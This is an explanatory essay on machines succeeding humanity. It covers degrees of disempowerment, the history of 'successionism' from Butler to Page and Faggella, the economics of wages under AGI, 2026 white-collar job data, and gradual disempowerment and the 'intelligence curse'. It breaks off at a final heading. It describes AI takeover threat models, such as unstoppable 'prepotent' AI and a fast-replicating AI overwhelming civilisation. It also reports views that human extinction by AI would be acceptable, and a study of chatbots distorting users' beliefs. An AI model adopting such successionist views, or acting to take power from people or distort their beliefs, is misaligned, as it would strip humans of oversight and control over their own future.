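# Machines as humanity's successors: how it could happen, whether it would be good, and what becomes of the people displaced

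## What it would mean for machines to succeed humanity

Machine succession is the possibility that machines take humanity's place as the beings that run the world. Novelists, mathematicians and philosophers have written about it since the nineteenth century, and over the past decade or so the people who build and fund artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to argue about it. Some expect it with dread, some look forward to it, and many others think it far-fetched. They do not always have the same event in mind, because "machines taking over" can mean either that people live comfortably without jobs or that no people are left.

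### Four degrees

In the mildest version, machines do the work but humans still run the world. At a container port, for example, software might schedule the ships and robots move the boxes, with no one earning a wage. The dockers would be displaced, having lost their livelihood to machines, but people would still own the port, sit on its board and elect the government that taxes it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert forecasts into camps and uses the term "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will go roughly this far and no further. Its adherents disagree about how much work machines will take, but even those who expect them to take nearly all of it think that people will stay in the economy, if only as owners of capital and as consumers.

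More is at stake when machines make the decisions, because people may lose the ability to overrule them. Suppose a finance minister receives a budget drafted by an AI system. She cannot follow its reasoning, but she signs because she remembers that things went worse the last time the cabinet overruled it. Now suppose the same thing happens in every ministry, court and boardroom. The minister has only delegated if she could still reject the budget and have that decision take effect. If she could not, the country has reached disempowerment, in which humans are alive but can no longer steer what happens to them, and succession has begun, even if nobody there is poor. This could happen through a handover, meaning a deliberate transfer of decisions to machines, or because machines seized power. It could also happen through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence in small steps without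 any seizure.

Humans could then lose their resources as well. In a farming valley, for example, data centres and chip factories could outbid the villages for water and electricity, and finally for the land. The villagers would live on whatever the machines or the machines' owners left them. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) imagines a "machine economy" of mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight that flourishes while the "human economy" of health care, farming, schooling and entertainment languishes.

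Finally, humans could be extinct while machines keep the mines and power stations running. The population could dwindle because people stopped having children, without anyone being killed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) also allows for a willing extinction, in which humanity has the power to save itself at every point and never uses it.

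None of these outcomes necessarily leads to the next. Owners who have stopped working can still vote and give orders, and machines that govern might leave people their houses and savings. Even people with no property could live on for centuries as wards. Critch and Krueger make similar distinctions with more exact definitions. "Transformative" AI changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is "prepotent" if, also, no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if all of them agreed to try. It is "unsurvivable" if the human species could not survive what follows. Each category is a subset of the one before, so an AI could be unstoppable and still leave people alive, perhaps with some ability to influence what it does.

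Critch and Krueger doubt that humans would survive by luck. Humans need clean water, digestible food, and narrow ranges of temperature, air pressure and oxygen, whereas machines already work on the seabed and on Mars. If an unstoppable change to the whole planet were not designed around human needs, it would probably violate one of those conditions eventually. On their argument, humans could survive, but only if somebody took great care to make that happen.

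A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and Critch and Krueger suggest that a fast-replicating AI might do the same to a civilisation. Such an AI would not have to hold an office first, or be a superintelligence, the usual word for an AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task.

### Who the successors would be

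Most writers on the subject assume that the successor would be designed AI, a system that engineers build and train without copying any particular person. But it could also be an emulation, or upload, which is a working copy of one human mind run on a computer. Or it could be people themselves, if implants, genetic changes or a merger with machines altered them so much that people could reasonably disagree about whether to call them human.

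What humanity would lose depends a good deal on what kind of successor replaces it. A designed AI might share little with people beyond the text it learned from, while an emulation would start out with somebody's memories and attachments. The emulation might not feel anything, though. *Life's third act* (Axios, 2017) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who asks whether uploading yourself into a robot with no inner experience would amount to suicide from your own point of view, even if your friends never noticed. Tegmark also has a more hopeful picture of altered humans. In his terms, bacteria are "Life 1.0", which changes only by evolution, and humans are "Life 2.0", which can also learn. "Life 3.0" will arrive when people and their machines can redesign bodies too.

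If successors of that last sort took over, it might be fairer to say that humanity had grown up than that it had been replaced. Google co-founder Larry Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this is unlikely to happen by default. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), he points out that people have never merged with their tools, even though surgeons could implant swords in arms, and that human chess masters eventually stopped adding anything to the engines they teamed up with. If he is right, designed AI is the kind of successor that deserves the most thought.

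In 2026 the essayist Rudolf Laine drew a distinction that applies across all of these. In control succession, machines rather than humans make the decisions that steer the future. In experiential succession, machines rather than humans are the beings whose experiences give the future its value. Laine used the terms for two views that people hold. He found the mild form of the control view quite reasonable, since an incorruptible AI might well improve on a human bureaucracy, but he was troubled by the idea that humans should not choose or judge at all, even about their own lives. The experiential view holds that a universe with AIs but no organic life could still be good, and possibly better than a human one. That requires at least some machines to be moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake.

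Either kind of succession can happen alone. Machines that feel nothing could govern a planet of contented people, which would be only control succession. Or a few thousand human owners might command billions of emulations that do feel, in which case humans would keep power but machines would experience nearly all the world's joy and misery. Alexander tells two stories that illustrate how much it matters whether machines have experiences. In one, AIs and cyborgs with hopes, art and political squabbles spread through the galaxy and remember their human forebears fondly, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out. In the other, an unconscious machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Humans may be gone in both, but Alexander could accept something close to the first and considers the second a catastrophe, largely because nobody would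 be left to experience anything.

### Will it happen, and would it be good?

Predicting that machines will succeed humanity is different from judging that they should, but people easily slip from one to the other. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, predicts that ideologies presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic, inevitable or some mixture of these will spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about AI's dangers. When combined, these claims reinforce each other. If succession is inevitable, objecting to it looks futile, and if it is desirable, nobody has a reason to check whether it could be stopped. Kulveit explains why these ideas might spread but leaves open whether any of them is true.

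Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent debates about AI's future depend mostly on philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over the long run, and much less on facts about the machines. On whether succession would be good, the philosopher Émile Torres, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), distinguishes "pro-extinctionism", the claim that our species should be replaced, from "extinction neutralism", the view that it does not much matter whether our species survives once its successors exist.

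Still, a plain grid is enough to show that the two questions are independent, because every square has somebody in it.

| | Succession would be good | Succession would be bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | Larry Page, who foresaw a contest of intelligences that the best would win, and wanted it (Metz and colleagues) | Critch, who put the chance that humanity does not survive AI at about 85% |
| **Unlikely, at least by default** | Scott Alexander, who could accept AI heirs of the right kind but does not expect that kind to appear unaided (Astral Codex Ten) | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think people can and should keep control of AI |

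Critch's figure is a personal estimate. About 35 points of it come from losing control of one of the first systems with general, human-level abilities, and the other 50 from people gradually ceding the economy to machines afterwards. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and other inventions that took decades to spread. Alexander does not quite fit his square. He does not expect a good succession, and he takes the bad kind seriously enough to want a great deal of work done first.

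### From Butler to "successionism"

The idea that machines could succeed humanity is almost as old as the theory of evolution. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". Butler was a young Englishman who had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, had already published a dialogue about it in the same paper. In the letter he treated machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by human selection as animals are by natural selection, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He thought people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off for it, because machines would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring.

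That argument is reassuring only while the dependence lasts. Butler saw this and added that machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and said that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun. It is unclear how far he was joking, since he offered the knob on a tobacco pipe as an example of a vestigial organ, but he developed the idea into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

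Computers made Butler's satire seem closer to a forecast. Critch and Krueger quote Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage. In 1965 his wartime colleague, the mathematician I. J. Good, explained how machines could surpass people. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than any human at such tasks could design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The roboticist Hans Moravec dropped that condition in *Mind Children* (1988), where he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would in time outgrow their parents, and thought people should accept this. In *The AI Apocalypse*,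 Thelot (2026) names Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as earlier proponents of today's techno-utopian dream that technology will free the mind from the body.

Larry Page and Elon Musk argued about machines succeeding humanity at Musk's 44th birthday party in California's wine country in July 2015, according to Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests. After dinner, Page described a digital utopia in which humans merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed for resources. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", a variant of "speciesist", the word philosophers use for someone who gives a being's interests more or less weight only because of its species. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument to 2013 instead, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Max Tegmark remembered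 Page calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

Musk himself gave the harshest version, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he co-founded. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived, an exchange quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. He also told the jury that OpenAI existed because of Page's insult, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Musk's account deserves some caution because it suited his case and differs from the guests' account of what Page said.

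Others have since argued Page's side publicly, including the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella. He wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", which the Center for Genetics and Society, relaying a magazine report, explains as an intelligence you would gladly prefer over humanity to determine the future of life. Critch, who opposes this general attitude, named it "successionism" in 2024, "for lack of a better term". He defined it as foreseeing that machine species will bring about human extinction within our lifetimes, and accepting that. His definition includes people who have no theory about succession, such as those too selfish or shortsighted to care, as well as misanthropes, people in love with an AI and people who regard AIs as humanity's children. He guessed from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not from a survey, that between 1% and 10% of AI developers felt this way.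 The word now usually means something more like a doctrine, that succession by machines would be good or that nobody should resist it.

Critch also gave an 80% chance that AI with general, human-level abilities would arrive before the end of 2029. Amadori and colleagues cite measurements showing that the tasks AI systems could complete on their own grew from about 30 seconds of work in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025. As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, sometimes working in large teams of AI agents. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, though people still own those companies and hold public office. Methods for alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people intend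 or value, have not kept up and remain unreliable.

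## How machines replace human labour, and what happens to wages

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

An AI system that can finish a day's programming on its own does not necessarily take anyone's job, because machines usually take over one task at a time. Economists who study automation therefore split jobs into tasks. A plumbing firm's bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payers, prepares the tax return and warns the owner when cash is short. Software that reads invoices takes over only the data entry. If cheaper bookkeeping persuades the owner to have the accounts done weekly instead of quarterly, the bookkeeper may be as busy as before. If the owner wants no more bookkeeping, two firms can share one bookkeeper, and the other bookkeeper has to look for work.

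New tasks appear too. Somebody has to check the software's entries, and a firm that knows its cash position every morning might start offering its customers credit, which somebody has to administer. In 2018 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled what happens to labour as a race between automation and the creation of new tasks. Employment survived steam, electricity and computers largely because a person had to do each new task until somebody worked out how to mechanise it. People lose that advantage once a machine can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, because new work such as checking the invoice software can then go to other software.

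Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity and suppose that machines take over the simplest first. If enough more complex tasks always remain, people never run out of work. If complexity has an upper limit, wages collapse when machines reach it and can perform every task humans can, which is how the paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). Until then, wages depend on whether the number of machines grows fast enough to keep up with the tasks they have taken over.

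An invented economy along these lines has K machines and L workers. Machines do a share *a* of the tasks and people do the rest. No task can easily stand in for another, so output is

Y = 1 / [a²/K + (1 − a)²/L]

A worker earns whatever one more worker would add to output. Once machines can do everything, a worker and a machine are interchangeable, and the formula for output becomes Y = K + L, where Y is output, K is machines and L is workers.

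| | Tasks automated | Machines | Workers | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 300 | 100 | 300 | 2.25 | 75% |
| Automation spreads | 75% | 300 | 100 | 400 | 1 | 25% |
| Machines multiply | 75% | 900 | 100 | 800 | 4 | 50% |
| Automation is complete | 100% | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| Machines multiply again | 100% | 9,000 | 100 | 9,100 | 1 | 1% |

When automation spreads, output rises by a third but wages fall by more than half, because the same hundred workers crowd into half as many tasks. Tripling the number of machines then raises wages above their original level, because human work is now scarce relative to machines. Korinek and Suh likewise find that wages can fall before automation is complete, if it outpaces the accumulation of capital. After full automation, even ten times as many machines leave the wage unchanged, and the labour share,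 the part of national income paid to people for work, falls towards zero.

### The wage ceiling

What fixes the wage at that point is the cost of the machine alternative. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works this out for an economy that has AGI, which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power, or "compute", into any kind of useful work. For each kind of work he writes

work done = L + Q/α

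where L is the hours people put in, Q is the compute spent, and α is the compute needed to match one human hour. If nobody knows how to automate the task, α is infinite and the second term vanishes. With AGI every α is finite, though some may be so large that automation is not worth the expense.

If a machine needs α units of compute to do an hour of a person's work, and each unit is worth A dollars, no employer will pay that person more than A × α dollars an hour. For example, if replacing an hour of a lawyer's contract review takes 40 units at 50 cents each, a lawyer who charges $20 an hour can still find work, but one who charges $25 loses it to the machine. For people who can do several kinds of work, the one that takes the most compute to replicate sets the wage ceiling.

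The ceiling that AI's cost sets on wages can stay far above actual wages for years and then quickly fall below them. Suppose an analyst earns $60 an hour and AI could do the same work for $2,000 an hour, with that cost falling by 30% a year. After *n* years the ceiling is 2,000 × 0.7ⁿ dollars an hour. After five years it is still about $340, too high to affect the analyst's wage. It falls below $60 shortly before the tenth year and reaches $10 after about fifteen.

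Actual AI prices have been falling much faster than 30% a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, put the fall at 13-fold a year in September 2026, which would lower the ceiling from $2,000 to $10 in about two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test, which would lower the ceiling to $10 in less than two years, and only 3.23-fold on a harder one, which would take four and a half. But figures like these usually track the price of achieving a fixed score on a test. Employers also have to pay someone to check the output, and for physical work they have to buy robots and electricity, which may not get cheaper nearly as fast.

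In Restrepo's model, the ceiling eventually stops falling, and both α and A settle at positive values. He also proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI. To do so, he imagines moving a small, representative slice of the workforce into a zone without AGI, where they would produce as much per head as workers did before AGI. A competitive economy would keep them outside the zone only if their work outside it were worth at least that much.

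This result is optimistic, but it depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would also need land, fuel and metal, and would have to outbid the machine economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this problem, but answers that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that people own those resources anyway, so the sum of wages and rents would still rise. That would help landowners but do little for their tenants. The theorem is also about totals, which can rise even if the pay of some workers, such as translators, collapses.

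Labour's share of income falls even if wages hold up. If H is the compute it would take to copy all human work and Q is the compute the economy has, labour's share cannot exceed H/(Q + H), which shrinks towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ calculations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. By those estimates, the world's computers are equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, so labour's share would stay high for a long time after AGI arrived. But the brain may be a poor guide to the compute needed to copy human work, because software does not have to do a job the way a brain does. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If those agents can do a worker's job, labour's share would fall much sooner.

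How painful the change is for workers depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects machines to take over tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least compute, while workers move to the rest. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a skill, people who have that skill earn a premium until someone works it out. Their wage then drops at once to the cost of using a machine, and they have no other task to move to.

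### Horses, and the reply from comparative advantage

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. Tractors had first reduced the role of horses in farming and then eliminated it, and he expected the human role in production to shrink in the same way. Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) extended the comparison to wages. The number of working horses in England peaked in 1901, at about 3.25 million, decades after the railways had taken over long-distance haulage. Clark wrote that there was always some wage at which those horses could have kept their jobs, but it was less than the cost of their feed.

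The peak came late because trains brought more goods to the stations, and horses carted them the last few miles. The steam engine therefore raised the demand for horses for most of a century, until motor vehicles took over the carting too. This makes the history of human employment less reassuring, since a long period in which machines raise the demand for some kind of worker does not prove that they always will.

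People usually reject the comparison with horses because workers can retrain and horses could not. That objection holds as long as there are tasks that machines cannot learn, but it fails under AGI as Restrepo defines it. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee gave other reasons in 2015: people can own capital, they can vote, and they enjoy one another's company. Owning capital and voting might keep people fed when nobody needs their work, but neither raises the market wage of someone who has only labour to sell. The horse comparison therefore describes wages under full automation quite well, except in work where the customer wants a human being.

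Many economists would object that this overlooks comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or give 100 lessons, while a person can write one report or give two lessons. To give one lesson, the machine gives up one report, while the person gives up only half a report. Both therefore gain if the person teaches and trades lessons for the machine's reports. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin's episode about Restrepo's paper, discusses the same point with people in the place of ants. Even a vastly superior being could have a reason to trade with small and weak creatures, because it has better uses for some of its time.

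The principle is correct, but we can infer very little from it about how much the person earns. If the machine rents for $50 an hour, its lessons cost 50 cents each, so the person can earn at most a dollar an hour by giving two lessons. If the rent falls to $5, the person earns at most ten cents an hour. The person can still trade, but will starve unless food becomes correspondingly cheaper. It may not, because producing food takes land, water and energy, which the owners of machines also want.

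Restrepo explains why a person who specialised completely in teaching could not keep charging more than the machine does. He calls a task "bottleneck" work if, without more of it, the economy could not keep growing or the task's price would rise out of all proportion. Energy, food and logistics are his likely examples. If only people did such a task, their fixed number of hours would hold back everything else, so using machines for it too would be profitable, and the machines' cost would then set the price. Ricardo's theory predicts the same result when one trading partner is much larger than the other, because the larger partner ends up producing both goods.

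The wage would reach even a dollar an hour only if hiring a person cost nothing else. But employers also have to give instructions, correct mistakes and wait while people sleep. If this costs them more than a dollar an hour, they won't hire people at all.

### Work that people want from people

Some work might survive because customers care who does it. People still follow human chess tournaments, for example, even though engines have beaten the best players since the 1990s. Restrepo doubts that this preference will protect much work. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired, or would keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because it lacked "the human touch". He treats a preference for people as a handicap for machines that enough compute can overcome, and represents it in his formula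 by a high α.

In his model, people can still have jobs in "supplementary" work, meaning work the economy can grow without, such as hospitality, live performance, and arts and crafts. Machines may never take these jobs because the compute they would need is worth more elsewhere. Pay still stays under the ceiling, because firms would automate the work if people charged more.

Korinek and Suh, quoted in Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, are more hopeful. They consider societies that reserve certain jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, even though machines could do them. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", labour could stay scarce and wages could keep growing even if full automation were technically possible.

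The disagreement is about whether buyers want a result or a person. Somebody who wants a correct diagnosis will accept it from a machine. A parishioner who believes that only a human being can hear a confession won't accept a machine at any price, so no wage ceiling applies. Such preferences are clearly real, but nobody knows how much work they could support. Human chess, for example, supports very few professionals. If most income goes to the owners of compute, demand for human work will depend mostly on their tastes. Ten million owners who each employed five people would provide fifty million jobs, and everyone displaced from other work would be competing for them.

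### The argument for slow change

These models describe where an economy ends up but are vague about when. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the large effects will take decades, and they decline to predict what comes after that. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and adoption, in which people and firms gradually learn to use the products and change their habits and rules. Laboratories can greatly speed up invention without speeding up the other two. A later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, extends this even to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI.

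Safety is one such limit. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. An American hospital product illustrates why institutions are slow to trust newer methods in areas where safety matters. Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

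Where no lives are at stake, AI can spread only as fast as people and organisations change. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan points out that this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Earlier technologies were also slow to take effect. According to research by the historian Nicholas Crafts, described by the IMF (2025), steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, partly because owners first had to move workers into factories. Electricity later required owners to rebuild their production lines.

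Capable products also have to become reliable. *Lab vs. Life* explains that developers of self-driving cars needed years of trials on real roads to collect the data for their next version, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same in many other fields. Meanwhile, they think more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI. In effect, they predict that new tasks will keep going to people rather than machines for some time.

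I find the weakest part of the argument to be the analogy with electricity.

Factory owners had to buy electric motors and rearrange their buildings to use them, whereas an AI agent can use the same email, spreadsheets and ticketing system as a human employee. Employers also need reliable work and somebody to hold responsible when things go wrong, and those needs are harder to avoid than the need to reorganise the workplace.

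### The evidence of 2026

Tests on real work support the point about reliability. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that judges accepted only 2.5% of the best AI agent's work on a set of freelance projects in October 2025. Jones also describes a survey of 1,150 American workers, 40% of whom said that in the past month they had received low-quality AI-generated work that they or a colleague then had to redo. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they are still inconsistent. In one newer test, models work out figures from real spreadsheets and reports, such as what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) relays OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. An employer who needs the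 right figure every time would still have to pay somebody to check the model's answers.

Such work is also getting cheaper. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes the newest models as close to expert level at many things people do on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

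The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the workforce group RAISE US estimate that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million on the earlier trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people never being hired rather than to layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, that share hardly changed.

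The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the baseline. Earlier in the year, Burning Glass's chief economist, Levanon, estimated it at 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. He extended the 2015 to 2019 trend, in which employment in finance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9% a year. He also seems to have counted a larger group of jobs, since he describes the 3 million as about 8% of the expected total, which implies a total of more than 37 million.

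It is harder to say whether AI caused the gap. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers acknowledge other possible causes, including higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic-era hiring. Quartz (2026) notes that the heads of Meta and Salesforce admitted hiring too many people. Levanon replies that information, the sector closest to technology companies, accounts for less than a tenth of the shortfall. He adds that the effects of a correction should fade with time, whereas this gap has widened. His reply is persuasive about the recent widening but less so about how the gap began, because employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only on the last day of that month.

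Productivity fits the automation story somewhat better. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), the white-collar core produces more than 40% of US output with about 20% of the workers. Its output kept growing over three years in which its employment fell 1.9% from the peak. Unless pay per worker rose as fast as output per worker, labour's share of the income from these sectors fell. The task model predicts this fall, but any other way of producing more with fewer workers would have the same effect.

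So far the numbers are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that would be about 4.5% of expected white-collar employment after more than three years, and Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) found the overall job market fairly healthy in June. The count may also leave out some new kinds of work, because Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* explains that jobs created by a new technology are slow to appear in official statistics. The way the jobs went missing fits their account less well. Reorganising a firm around AI may take decades, but a manager who thinks AI can cover for a junior analyst only has to leave the vacancy unfilled.

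## How competition could drain human power without a takeover

A graduate whom nobody hires loses both a salary and the power to threaten to quit. Much of the influence that ordinary people have over companies and governments rests on threats like that, most of them unspoken. Employers treat staff well partly because staff can quit, and governments listen to citizens partly because citizens pay taxes and serve in the army. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this influence without any machine trying to take it. Companies, ministries and audiences would each keep choosing whatever served them best, which would increasingly be a machine, and institutions that no longer needed people would slowly stop serving them.

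People who rely on machines but can still overrule them, like the finance minister who can still reject a budget, have not been disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only where people have no realistic way to regain their influence. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Suppose the purchasing software of a hundred companies bids up the price of a region's electricity until its hospitals have to close wards. The region's people have lost the ability to keep their hospitals fully running, although no human or machine set out to close the wards.

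### What people supply now

In the economy, people do the work, decide what companies do, and buy much of what companies make. If machines do the work, people can no longer halt production by striking. Managers may keep their influence over the company a little longer than junior staff. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect large firms to stop hiring at entry level, cut junior staff at the next recession, and then work upwards through management. At the last stage, which they call their most speculative, a board concludes that software runs the company better than its chief executive does. All this could happen even if nobody wants a company without people, as long as each firm fears a cheaper rival.

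Companies would still need customers, but those customers need not be wage earners. A mine can sell metal to a robot maker that sells robots back to the mine, and both can sell to an owner who wants to colonise Mars. Drago and Laine expect café chains to become irrelevant in such an economy while landlords and energy companies make more money than ever. Households would still want coffee, but without money they could no longer influence what companies produce.

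States need people's money, work and obedience. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the police and soldiers waiting for them did not shoot. A government with automated police would not run the risk of their holding fire, and one funded by taxes on AI companies would have little to fear from a tax strike. Officials could not leak or delay a scandalous plan if software had drafted it and was carrying it out.

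New weapons have shifted power both towards and away from ordinary people before. Drago and Laine cite an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study by McInnes and colleagues of how competition shapes states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron could arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and after that power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could undo this, because whoever owned the drones would need few soldiers. A government that disliked this prospect might still buy them because it feared a neighbour that already had them.

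Culture has also depended on people to make it and pass it on. A creed that killed everyone who adopted it would run out of followers, so culture has had to suit people at least well enough to keep them alive. That restraint was never strong, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that Nazism spread rapidly even though it led millions of Germans to their deaths. The restraint weakens further when machines write the songs and the news, choose who sees them and keep people company, because ideas can then spread without people passing them on.

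*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for early signs of such influence. The researchers checked whether the chatbot might be distorting a user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions. They did not count deference alone, since people can take good advice without coming to believe anything false. They found a severe risk of distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly.

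When people lose influence over one system, they become more likely to lose it over others. For example, if one AI company paid most of a province's taxes and asked for cheap electricity, the provincial government, which once worried about the unions, might agree. Households would then pay more for electricity and spend less in town, so the shops that advertised in the local newspaper would close, and then the newspaper would too. People would get their news from the company's own assistant, and when the company asked for more land, fewer of them would hear about the drawbacks.

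*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture instead, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media as proof that algorithms can already radicalise politics and shift elections. That evidence is weaker than it sounds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one for three months around the 2020 American election, and the users' political attitudes hardly changed. An experiment on individuals could miss effects on a whole society, but the economic route still needs fewer assumptions, because losing wages reduces people's bargaining power whatever they believe.

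This could happen without looking like an emergency. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a speculative scenario, set around 2049, in which governments rush relief to each industry as it visibly collapses but never address people's gradual loss of their place in the economy. Elections continue in this scenario, but representatives only approve what machines recommend.

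### The intelligence curse

In the financial part of this argument, which Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse", governments and companies earn their income from AI and so lose the incentive to invest in people. They model it on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Like oil, AI takes immense capital to develop, and a few organisations control it. Its owners also do not need an educated population to collect the revenue.

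Their example of teachers shows why this is a separate problem from automation. Parents may always prefer human teachers. But governments pay for schools partly because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If the pupils will never earn anything, that reason disappears, and teachers can lose their jobs even though no machine has replaced them.

Tax figures are a rough sign of whether the curse is arriving. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Drago and Laine would treat a rise in the corporate tax share towards these resource-state levels as the warning sign. But Norway and Congo have similar shares and very different living standards. Norwegians are among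 the richest people in the world, while an estimated 73.5% of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

AI could be worse than oil in some ways. Oil runs out, which gives even a careless ruler a reason to prepare people for other work, and an oil state still needs humans in its army and ministries. But citizens can use AI themselves, for example to fight an eviction or go through a city's accounts, while few people have a direct use for crude oil.

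### What oil has done to governments

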